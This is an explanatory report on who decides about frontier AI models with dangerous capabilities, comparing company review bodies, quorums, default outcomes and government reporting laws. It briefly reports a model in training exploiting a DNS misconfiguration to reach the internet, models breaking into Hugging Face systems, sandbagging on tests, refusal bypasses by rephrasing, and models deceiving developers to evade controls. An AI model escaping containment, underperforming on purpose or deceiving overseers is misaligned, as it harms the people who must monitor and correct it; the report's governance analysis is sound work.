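# Who decides when a frontier AI model shows a dangerous capability: review bodies, quorums and decisions under time pressure

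## What is a capability event, and what must a review decide?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models can write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The same skills can also be used for harm. A model that finds security flaws for the people who maintain a hospital's network can also find them for an extortionist. The companies that build frontier models therefore test them for dangerous abilities, chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. When a test or an accident suggests that a model has such an ability, someone has to decide, often within days and on incomplete evidence, whether to continue, restrict, pause or withhold it.

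The tests are called capability evaluations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped produce, defines evaluations broadly as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or impacts, before or after release. An evaluation may be a list of exam questions, or it may compare novices who attempt a task with the model's help against novices who have only the internet.

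A capability threshold is a description, written in advance, of an ability that would call for more protection or a new decision. OpenAI's risk policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two for each risk area. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human involvement, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such thresholds as an escalation mechanism in which crossing one triggers further scrutiny and safeguards.

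Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capability. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, limit access to vetted users, and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. OpenAI's policy requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at the High threshold, and during development for one at Critical, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

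Most large developers have something similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### Three kinds of event

A capability event is a test result, incident or forecast suggesting that a model has, or may soon have, a capability that could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. What a decision can still achieve depends largely on where the model is in its development or deployment when the evidence arrives.

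Some capability events are test results from before a model's release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At this stage the model is still on its developer's machines, and the developer chooses the timetable. Forecasts mostly fall into this group too, since OpenAI's policy is to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

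Other capability events are incidents during training or use. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run was still going. Reviewers of an incident may have to start while the model is still acting, with a partial log instead of a finished test report.

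The remaining events are new evidence about a model already released. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request, for example in the past tense, got around models' refusal training. The model has not changed, but a judgement that relied on those refusals now needs to be reconsidered. Outsiders may also connect a released model to new tools, or to software that helps it plan, so that it can do things its original testers never saw. By the time such evidence appears, people depend on the model, and some of them may already have misused it.

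### Why a result rarely settles the matter

A test shows only what testers manage to draw out of the model, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tries to approximate a determined adversary by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world, because elicitation techniques keep improving.

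Many tests are also proxies. Directly measuring whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon would require asking someone to make one. OpenAI's automated tests instead cover the knowledge needed at five stages, from idea to release of the agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. The company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that the model may have crossed the real threshold. If the scores leave reviewers unsure, they can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as laboratory studies, attacks by expert testers or an assessment by an outside organisation.

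Proxies can mislead in both directions. Bengio and colleagues note that models sometimes reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates the score. Tests can also miss problems that appear in use. In one study they describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and found them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. Researchers have also observed models in experiments performing below their ability on tests, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's approach is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

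*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. The paper also separates ability, which is what a model can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that can break into a server when a tester asks it to may never attempt this unasked. Ability matters most for misuse by criminals, since the criminal supplies the intention. When a model has acted on its own, propensity matters at least as much as ability.

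All this explains a phrase that recurs in company announcements. "We cannot rule out" that a model has a capability is a statement about the evidence. "The model has shown" the capability is a statement about the model. Some invented numbers make the difference plainer. Suppose that reviewers start with a 20% suspicion that a model has some dangerous skill, and that their test brings the skill out in 70% of the models that have it and never in a model that lacks it. If the test finds the skill, the question is closed. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has it anyway is

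(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 0.07.

The clean result has cut the probability that the model has the skill by about two thirds, but the reviewers still cannot rule it out. They could say the same if the remaining probability were 60%. Because "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, it is a poor guide to action unless someone has decided beforehand how much doubt is enough to act on.

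In practice, doubt about a model's capabilities has been enough to trigger extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with added protections because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Sometimes more testing confirms the capability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI moved from saying that Astra might reach the Critical threshold to saying that it did.

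### The possible decisions, and which of them a company can undo

A review usually has more options than stopping or going ahead. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most drastic, except for notification, which can accompany any of the others.

| Decision | What happens | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Further testing | Testers gather more evidence while the model keeps its current status | Yes, though the time is gone |
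| Added safeguards | Use or release goes ahead with stronger monitoring, refusals or security | Yes |
| Restricted access | Only vetted users or a small first group can use the model | Access yes; what users have already done with it, no |
| Hold on release | The model stays inside the company | Yes |
| Hold on training or internal use | Some or all work with the model stops | Yes |
| Withdrawal | The company ends access to a released model | Yes, if the company runs the model on its own servers; if the weights are public, full withdrawal is impossible |
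| Notifying a government | Officials learn of the finding | No |

Companies combine these. OpenAI responded to the first Astra results with stricter security, a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the new standard, and a plan to test the model with government agencies. Holds can also be partial and short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for models meant for release, while the company's largest planned run of that type remained on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of 18 November, names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

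A company can later relax almost every restrictive step in the table. The obvious exception is deleting a model's weights, which Bengio and colleagues mention as a commitment in some company policies. Permission is harder to take back. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can cut off access but cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help. If it publishes the weights, anyone may keep a copy, and nobody can recall them all. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect. Reviewers who are unsure can therefore usually gain time by holding the model back, but they may have nothing further to decide after a mistaken release.

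### Two ways to be wrong

Holding a model still has drawbacks. A review can err by letting a dangerous model proceed (a missed danger) or by stopping a safe one (a needless hold). "Dangerous" and "safe" here describe the model together with its safeguards and the access being offered, since a model that would be reckless to publish may be harmless in an isolated test environment.

A needless hold does harm. OpenAI reported that its tighter security standards brought great cost and delays to its research. A company that delays may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the public waits longer for the model's benefits, including its use by defenders to repair the flaws it finds. Governments risk the same two errors on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If governments act early, their rules may be ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence,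 they may leave society exposed.

Given the same evidence, a reviewer who stops models on weaker suspicion will miss fewer dangers but impose more needless holds. Only better evidence reduces both errors. A needless hold immediately delays the developer and reduces its revenue, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on outsiders. Bengio and colleagues list this mismatch as one reason companies may invest too little in reducing risk. It also gives a company's own reviewers a standing reason to fear needless holds more than an outsider would.

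### When a decision counts

A review body is a group assigned to examine a capability event and either decide what to do about it or advise the person who decides. Three procedural terms describe how the group reaches a conclusion.

A review body's quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The quorum rule can also require certain kinds of members, such as at least one security specialist. The body's voting rule is the number of votes needed for a given outcome, which can differ by outcome. For example, a body of five might require four votes to release a model and only two to hold it. The default outcome is what happens if the body does not decide in time.

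The default outcome when a review body makes no decision gets less attention than the vote, but it can matter more. OpenAI's monitoring procedure of August 2026 sets a default for highest-priority alerts about a model in training or testing. If the staff on call cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so silence or disagreement leads to a hold. If a release instead has a fixed date and goes ahead unless the review body objects, failing to reach a quorum because two members are travelling has the same effect as a vote to release.

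### Advising, deciding and accepting a risk

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal group of company leaders that reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. On safeguards, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence that they work, or call for stronger measures or different terms of release. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and may decide without the group. The group's written rules set no quorum or voting rule, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. By contrast, the chip maker NVIDIA's policy, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, calls for an independent committee to approve the risk assessment of any model in its highest risk class, which gives the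 committee a share in the decision.

A review body may also face two kinds of question, one about facts and one about acceptable risk. Whether a model can find unknown flaws in hardened systems is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. Deciding whether a 7% chance that it can is low enough to release it requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which cannot be settled by test results. Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory,、lists analyses of a model's capabilities separately from "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its account of its risk assessments. Participants at an expert meeting described the question "how safe is safe enough?" as laden with value judgements, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In aviation, the US regulator limits the probability of failures that would prevent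 safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI companies typically have no such figure, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

The answer to one of the two questions can change while the other stays the same, even for a single model. OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust the safeguards it requires, under certain conditions, if a rival has released an equally capable system without comparable protection. The rival's release gives reviewers no new evidence about what OpenAI's model can do, but it changes how much risk the model would add, because the rival's system is already available. A computer security specialist is well placed to judge the capability but has no special authority on how much added risk the public should bear.

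Review bodies have no standard name or form. Bengio and colleagues mention internal decision-making panels, oversight and advisory committees, trusts and AI ethics boards. A body's name is little guide to whether it can stop a release or only recommend that someone else do so.

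## Who decides inside AI companies now?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, senior executives make the final decision about a dangerous model after employees have tested it and written up the risk. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide. The more important differences are in who has to agree beforehand and who could overturn the decision afterwards.

### OpenAI: from a test score to a decision

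OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights, are covered if they make an old risk report out of date. The framework covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk at that stage. In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies.

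Suppose a new model scores above the indicative threshold for High cyber capability. Staff put the score into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how reviewers interpret it, such as a fault in the test. The SAG then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The score doesn't bind the group, because OpenAI asks for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, adds that some tests can help rule a capability out but cannot establish that a model has it. Reviewers can therefore decide that a high-scoring model is still below the threshold. They can also decide that a lower-scoring model has crossed it, as OpenAI has done when it could not rule a capability out.

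If the model is over the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence that those safeguards work, and estimates the risk that remains. For criminal users, OpenAI accepts arguments that users cannot get the harmful help out of the model, that monitoring would catch them before the harm grew too large, or that the people given access would not misuse it. As evidence, OpenAI suggests measuring how long it takes to patch a newly discovered way around the model's refusals, or how many accounts a tester can open without detection.

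The SAG uses both reports to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough, and also considers what rival models already make possible. Its recommendation should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This seems sensible, but it makes avoiding needless holds part of the group's instructions. The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to release the model and formally accepts the remaining risk.

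The chief executive answers to the board of directors. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the chief executive to wait for either, so the board may learn of a release it disagrees with only after the model is in use.

### How independent is the Safety Advisory Group?

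Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. So the person the group advises also chooses its members and can replace them within a year. OpenAI says short terms bring in fresh perspectives, while reappointment preserves experience. Both are reasonable aims, but a short term might make it harder for a member to oppose the chief executive on an important release.

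OpenAI's framework sets no quorum, voting rule or minimum size for the group, and it leaves the group's final decisions to the chair. A review by the chair and one colleague would therefore be valid, and the chair could submit a recommendation that most members opposed. OpenAI may well have stricter internal rules, but the framework does not include them.

OpenAI lets leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) so that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by never finishing its review. This is useful when leadership wants to stop a model at once, but the same clause also lets leadership release a model without waiting for the group. The framework does not distinguish between the two cases.

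If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, staff can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the chair is supposed to work with leadership on any immediate response. OpenAI sets no deadline for this process or for deciding what should happen to the model. The 30-minute limit on the most serious monitoring alerts applies only to the staff on call, who can pause a single run.

Some checks don't depend on who sits on the SAG. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of test results and recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but the list of what it will publish doesn't include the SAG's recommendation. If the chief executive overruled the SAG, the public might never learn of it.

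Outside experts can take part if OpenAI asks them to. The SAG "may opt" for an independent opinion on the evidence, which is then one of the things it considers. In December 2025, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg notice, reported that the company would set up a Frontier Risk Council to bring in experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its teams. OpenAI described this council, too, as an advisory group.

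### A framework under revision

On 18 August 2026, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI said the revision would bring together its newer safeguards across training and release, and better fit future models and the environments in which they work. It gave no date and did not mention any change to the SAG, its membership or its powers.

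In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level of capability. The existing framework was still in force when OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached that level, so the company made its first decisions about a Critical model under decision-making rules it had meant to revisit first.

No rewritten framework was publicly known by late November. The newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* page, dated 30 October to 9 November, cover other matters, including a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On 18 November, however, OpenAI published a partial description of its current practice, which divides a model's life into three stages: research, in which the model stays in an isolated environment; internal deployment, in which employees use it under close monitoring; and external deployment.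 A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

These reviews fill a gap, since the 2025 framework concentrates on release, and an accident like the one at Hugging Face happens well before that. OpenAI is less specific about who conducts them. Staff "may" take their determinations to the SAG, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. If "may" makes this step optional, a model could move from research into use by employees without the SAG having considered it.

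The 2026 legal document refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of how OpenAI makes release decisions, so the chief executive's role stays the same. It adds a role for the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union, which oversees serious risks for EU purposes. The document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's rule is not to release a model without further protection if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It must also record why it found a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement, which would let a later reviewer check whether those conditions had arisen.

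OpenAI and the *Financial Times* also disagree about who does the work that the SAG reviews. The newspaper reported in August that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

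The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, but the accounts disagree on whether this still amounts to a preparedness team. Constantin worried that no single team now has a full view of the risks, and OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does. For the SAG, it matters in practice whether anyone below Jain still compares risks across subjects before a report reaches the group. If nobody does, a model with moderate skill in both hacking and laboratory work could look acceptable to two specialists who each assess only one of those skills.

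### Anthropic: two officers, a board and a trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, staff compiled a report on a model's capabilities and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for making sure the company followed the policy. The two jointly decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting, but this requirement gave neither body a vote.

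Anthropic's arrangement resembles OpenAI's, except that Anthropic named a second person in the decision itself and its board heard about a release before it happened. The value of the second signature depends on whether the officer can refuse to sign without risking their job, which is hard for an employee of the company.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, Anthropic now bases these decisions on published Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous its models are and why it has chosen to continue. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that each report assesses both overall risk and marginal risk. Marginal risk is the part that Anthropic adds to what would exist anyway, given what its competitors are doing. Anthropic can therefore report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and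 still decide to proceed.

If Anthropic bases a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. This requirement seems well aimed, because "Our competitors are doing it anyway" is probably the argument a company under commercial pressure finds easiest to believe, and the rule prevents executives from accepting it on their own. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's release, it must find that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's framework does not require the board to approve the change.

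The trust is the more unusual of Anthropic's two bodies. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic designed the trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, and planned for it to elect a majority of the board within four years. Its main power is therefore to choose board members, who can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. This power is serious, but it is slow to use when a release is days away.

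One early commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that Anthropic's board could already dismiss the chief executive in the public interest, even at great cost to shareholders, because the company is a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh other interests against profit. The commenter still expected the trust to provide no meaningful check in practice. The 2026 approval rule partly addresses this objection by giving the trustees a say in particular decisions, but its effect depends on how often Anthropic declares that it is relying on marginal risk. The executives who write the report have a large influence on that.

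Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It includes rules on how to choose external reviewers of Risk Reports, when they do their work and what access they receive. Version 3.3 had taken effect only on 26 May, according to Anthropic's list of versions. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it also means that anyone relying on a rule has to check whether it is still in force.

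Assessing a Risk Report takes a different kind of judgement from assessing a test score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) through eight linked claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Whoever approves the report has to decide whether these phrases together describe an acceptable risk. The report also covers Anthropic's review of a model before its own employees use it, and includes Claude's assessment of the argument.

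According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi's commentary on the company, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. This kind of answer is useful to a decision-maker because an outsider can agree with a conclusion and still find that the argument for it would not hold for the next model.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

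The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the decision to committees. When a model's test results come close to a dangerous level of capability, staff draw up a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The framework's examples of these bodies are the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. If the model has reached the dangerous level, the company makes it generally available only after the appropriate body has found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the release is safe enough.

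Formally, these councils have more power than OpenAI's SAG, because their role is to approve decisions and the SAG's is to recommend them. But the framework leaves open which council handles which case, who sits on each one, and what happens if two of them disagree. All three are also part of the company whose product they are judging. A council of executives could reach the same decisions as a single executive, with each member bearing less of the responsibility.

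Microsoft's February 2025 framework is closer to OpenAI's. Staff prepare a recommendation, in which they have to argue that the model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

The table compares the published rules. It uses the February 2025 versions for Google DeepMind and Microsoft. For Anthropic, it uses the May 2025 version and marks the 2026 changes.

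| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability report | Staff who write the response plan and safety case | Staff who write the release recommendation |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; since 2026 the board and trust must also approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | A corporate governance body, such as one of three named councils | Executive officers or delegates |
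| Who can reverse | Board | Board, through its general authority over the chief executive | Nobody named | Board, through general oversight |
| Quorum | None published | None in the 2025 version | None | None |
| Deadline for the decision | None, even on the fast track | None in the 2025 version | None | None |
| Outside voice | Optional expert opinions | Long-Term Benefit Trust; external reviewers of Risk Reports since 2026 | Optional consultation | Outside experts in testing, where appropriate |

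The quorum row is the most uniform in the table. Omitting a quorum makes some sense where one or two executives decide, since a quorum for a single person would be meaningless. It makes less sense for Google DeepMind's councils or for the SAG, whose advice on a biological risk is worth more if a biologist took part in the discussion.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the frameworks of twelve companies. Its 65 criteria are drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and fall under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who is responsible for decisions and who checks them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion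 would have scored 52%.

The 52% figure suggests that companies could fix much of the shortfall by adopting better rules that competitors have already written. It also means that the best rules in the industry, combined, would meet only about half of the study's standard.

Two of the gaps that the study found at almost every company affect who decides. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specify the capability at which they would pause development. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can clearly show that an executive's decision exceeded it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted eight companies out of twelve with conditions for halting development, which is probably compatible with the finding about pauses. A promise to halt if safeguards prove inadequate is a condition, but it leaves the company to judge when the condition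 has been met.

The method is limited because it scores only documents, and a company can follow a vague framework carefully or ignore a precise one. The choice of standard also matters. Nuclear power and aviation can estimate probabilities from decades of accidents, while a frontier developer that published an exact risk tolerance today might be inventing the number. This objection applies less to the governance criteria than to the others, because a company can write down who decides, who may overrule them and how many people must be present without any advance in the science of testing.

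### Should executives make the decision?

The argument for leaving the decision with executives is that they have access to the evidence and control the remedy. The evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company. Much of it is confidential, and some of it is staff impressions that never appear in a report. A chief executive can question the people who ran a test that same afternoon, and can also direct staff to fix a problem. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for providing the resources that the framework needs. An outside committee that found the safeguards too weak could not assign fifty engineers to improve them.

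Critics can reply that this argument is about access, which companies could also give to independent reviewers by showing them the same reports and letting them question the same staff. Chief executives also learn about most test results from employees who know when the release is due, so what they hear may be more optimistic than the evidence.

Speed is a better argument for executive control. When a model is attacking somebody's servers, the company shouldn't wait for a committee to assemble, and one person with clear authority can stop the work within minutes. But this only supports giving executives the power to stop a model, because releases are rarely so urgent. A company could let any senior officer impose a hold at once and require wider agreement to lift it. Some releases are urgent too, for example when security teams need a capable model to repair flaws that attackers have already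 found, but giving only those teams access would usually meet the need.

A single named person who accepted the risk is also easier to hold accountable than a committee, whose members can each blame the others. But accountability works only if somebody can find out about a bad decision and act on it. OpenAI's board can formally reverse the chief executive's decision, but to do so in time, directors would have to hear of a disagreement before the release, and the framework doesn't guarantee that.

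The executives who decide whether a model is safe to sell also answer for the revenue from selling it, which gives them a conflict of interest. The sums involved became very large in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, the company released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and began presenting its shares to investors for a stock market flotation the next day. These dates don't show that the flotation influenced the release, but they do show that the same executives can be responsible for a safety decision and a financial one at almost the same time.

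Executives can point to decisions that cost their companies money. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites his company's delay of its Mythos model, among other steps. The blogger thezvi accepts that these steps came at substantial cost but notes that outside circumstances had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Executives also have strong self-interested reasons to avoid a catastrophe, because a company whose model caused one would face lawsuits, new laws and perhaps its own collapse.

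These are fair points, and they rule out the crude objection that executives always choose profit, but they don't show that executives hold back every model they should. Because the public sees only the holds that companies announce, it doesn't know how often an executive found the evidence inconclusive and went ahead. Self-interest is also an incomplete safeguard, because the harm to victims can exceed the most a company can lose before it goes bankrupt.

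According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had set it back against competitors, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. They did not specify how to enforce these standards or what role governments would have.

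Executives could still make part of the decision. They are well placed to judge what a model can do and to order an immediate stop. Their claim to decide is weakest on how much risk outsiders should bear, especially when the reason for proceeding is that a competitor will do so anyway. Of the rules compared here, only Anthropic's approval requirement specifically covers that case, but the company itself decides when the requirement applies.

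## What can governments and outside evaluators decide?

Governments and independent evaluators can have four powers over a dangerous model: to be told about it, to inspect it, to publish a judgement on it, and to stop it. A law can grant one without the others, and most laws on frontier models so far grant the power to be told. Of the governments discussed here, only the European Union has given a regulator general authority to take such a model off the market.

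### The power to be told

Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the reporting deadlines in days.

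| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious security breach, such as theft of model weights; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
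| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

These deadlines bind the company. None of them obliges the authority to respond within a certain time.

A reporting deadline also applies only once something counts as an incident. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI model that reached the internet during training in September injured nobody, and whether it deceived anyone is open to argument. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that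 the company had nothing to report.

Definitions like these can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, gives the example of a law on reporting cyberattacks that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no agreed definition of a reportable incident.

US federal agencies have described the missing category well, but only in voluntary guidance. On 16 October 2026, three of them published ten practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An event doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into it, because the agent was in a sense following instructions. A near-miss is an event that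 fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. The agencies ask companies to share both kinds with them and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies don't have to do either unless another law requires it.

Incident reports also miss the most common capability event, a worrying test result. Two other duties partly cover such results, but neither is much use in an emergency. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, so a company could discover a dangerous capability at the start of a quarter and not report it until the end. The EU's code requires a signatory to give the AI Office a report on a model's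 risks and safeguards by the time it puts the model on the market.

### The power to inspect

The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, whereas an authority that can only read reports depends on the company's own tests. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, and it can run an evaluation if they are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and ask for access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks its other duties.

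A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission remains free to decide whether to use its powers. The alert gives outside experts a formal way to raise a concern that the company has not raised itself, which neither American state law provides.

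The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, and studies how well safeguards withstand attack. It has technical staff and access to important models, but it has no legal power to demand access or delay a release, so it relies on voluntary agreements with companies. These can work well while both sides want them to, and may give testers access sooner than a legal demand would. But a company that expected a bad result could offer less access or less time.

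The United States has a similar arrangement. Its testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The body, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was renamed after a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

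The center's job has changed little since it was renamed from CAISI to CAISSI. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce used almost identical wording for CAISI and also tasked it with developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Both descriptions are about facilitating tests.

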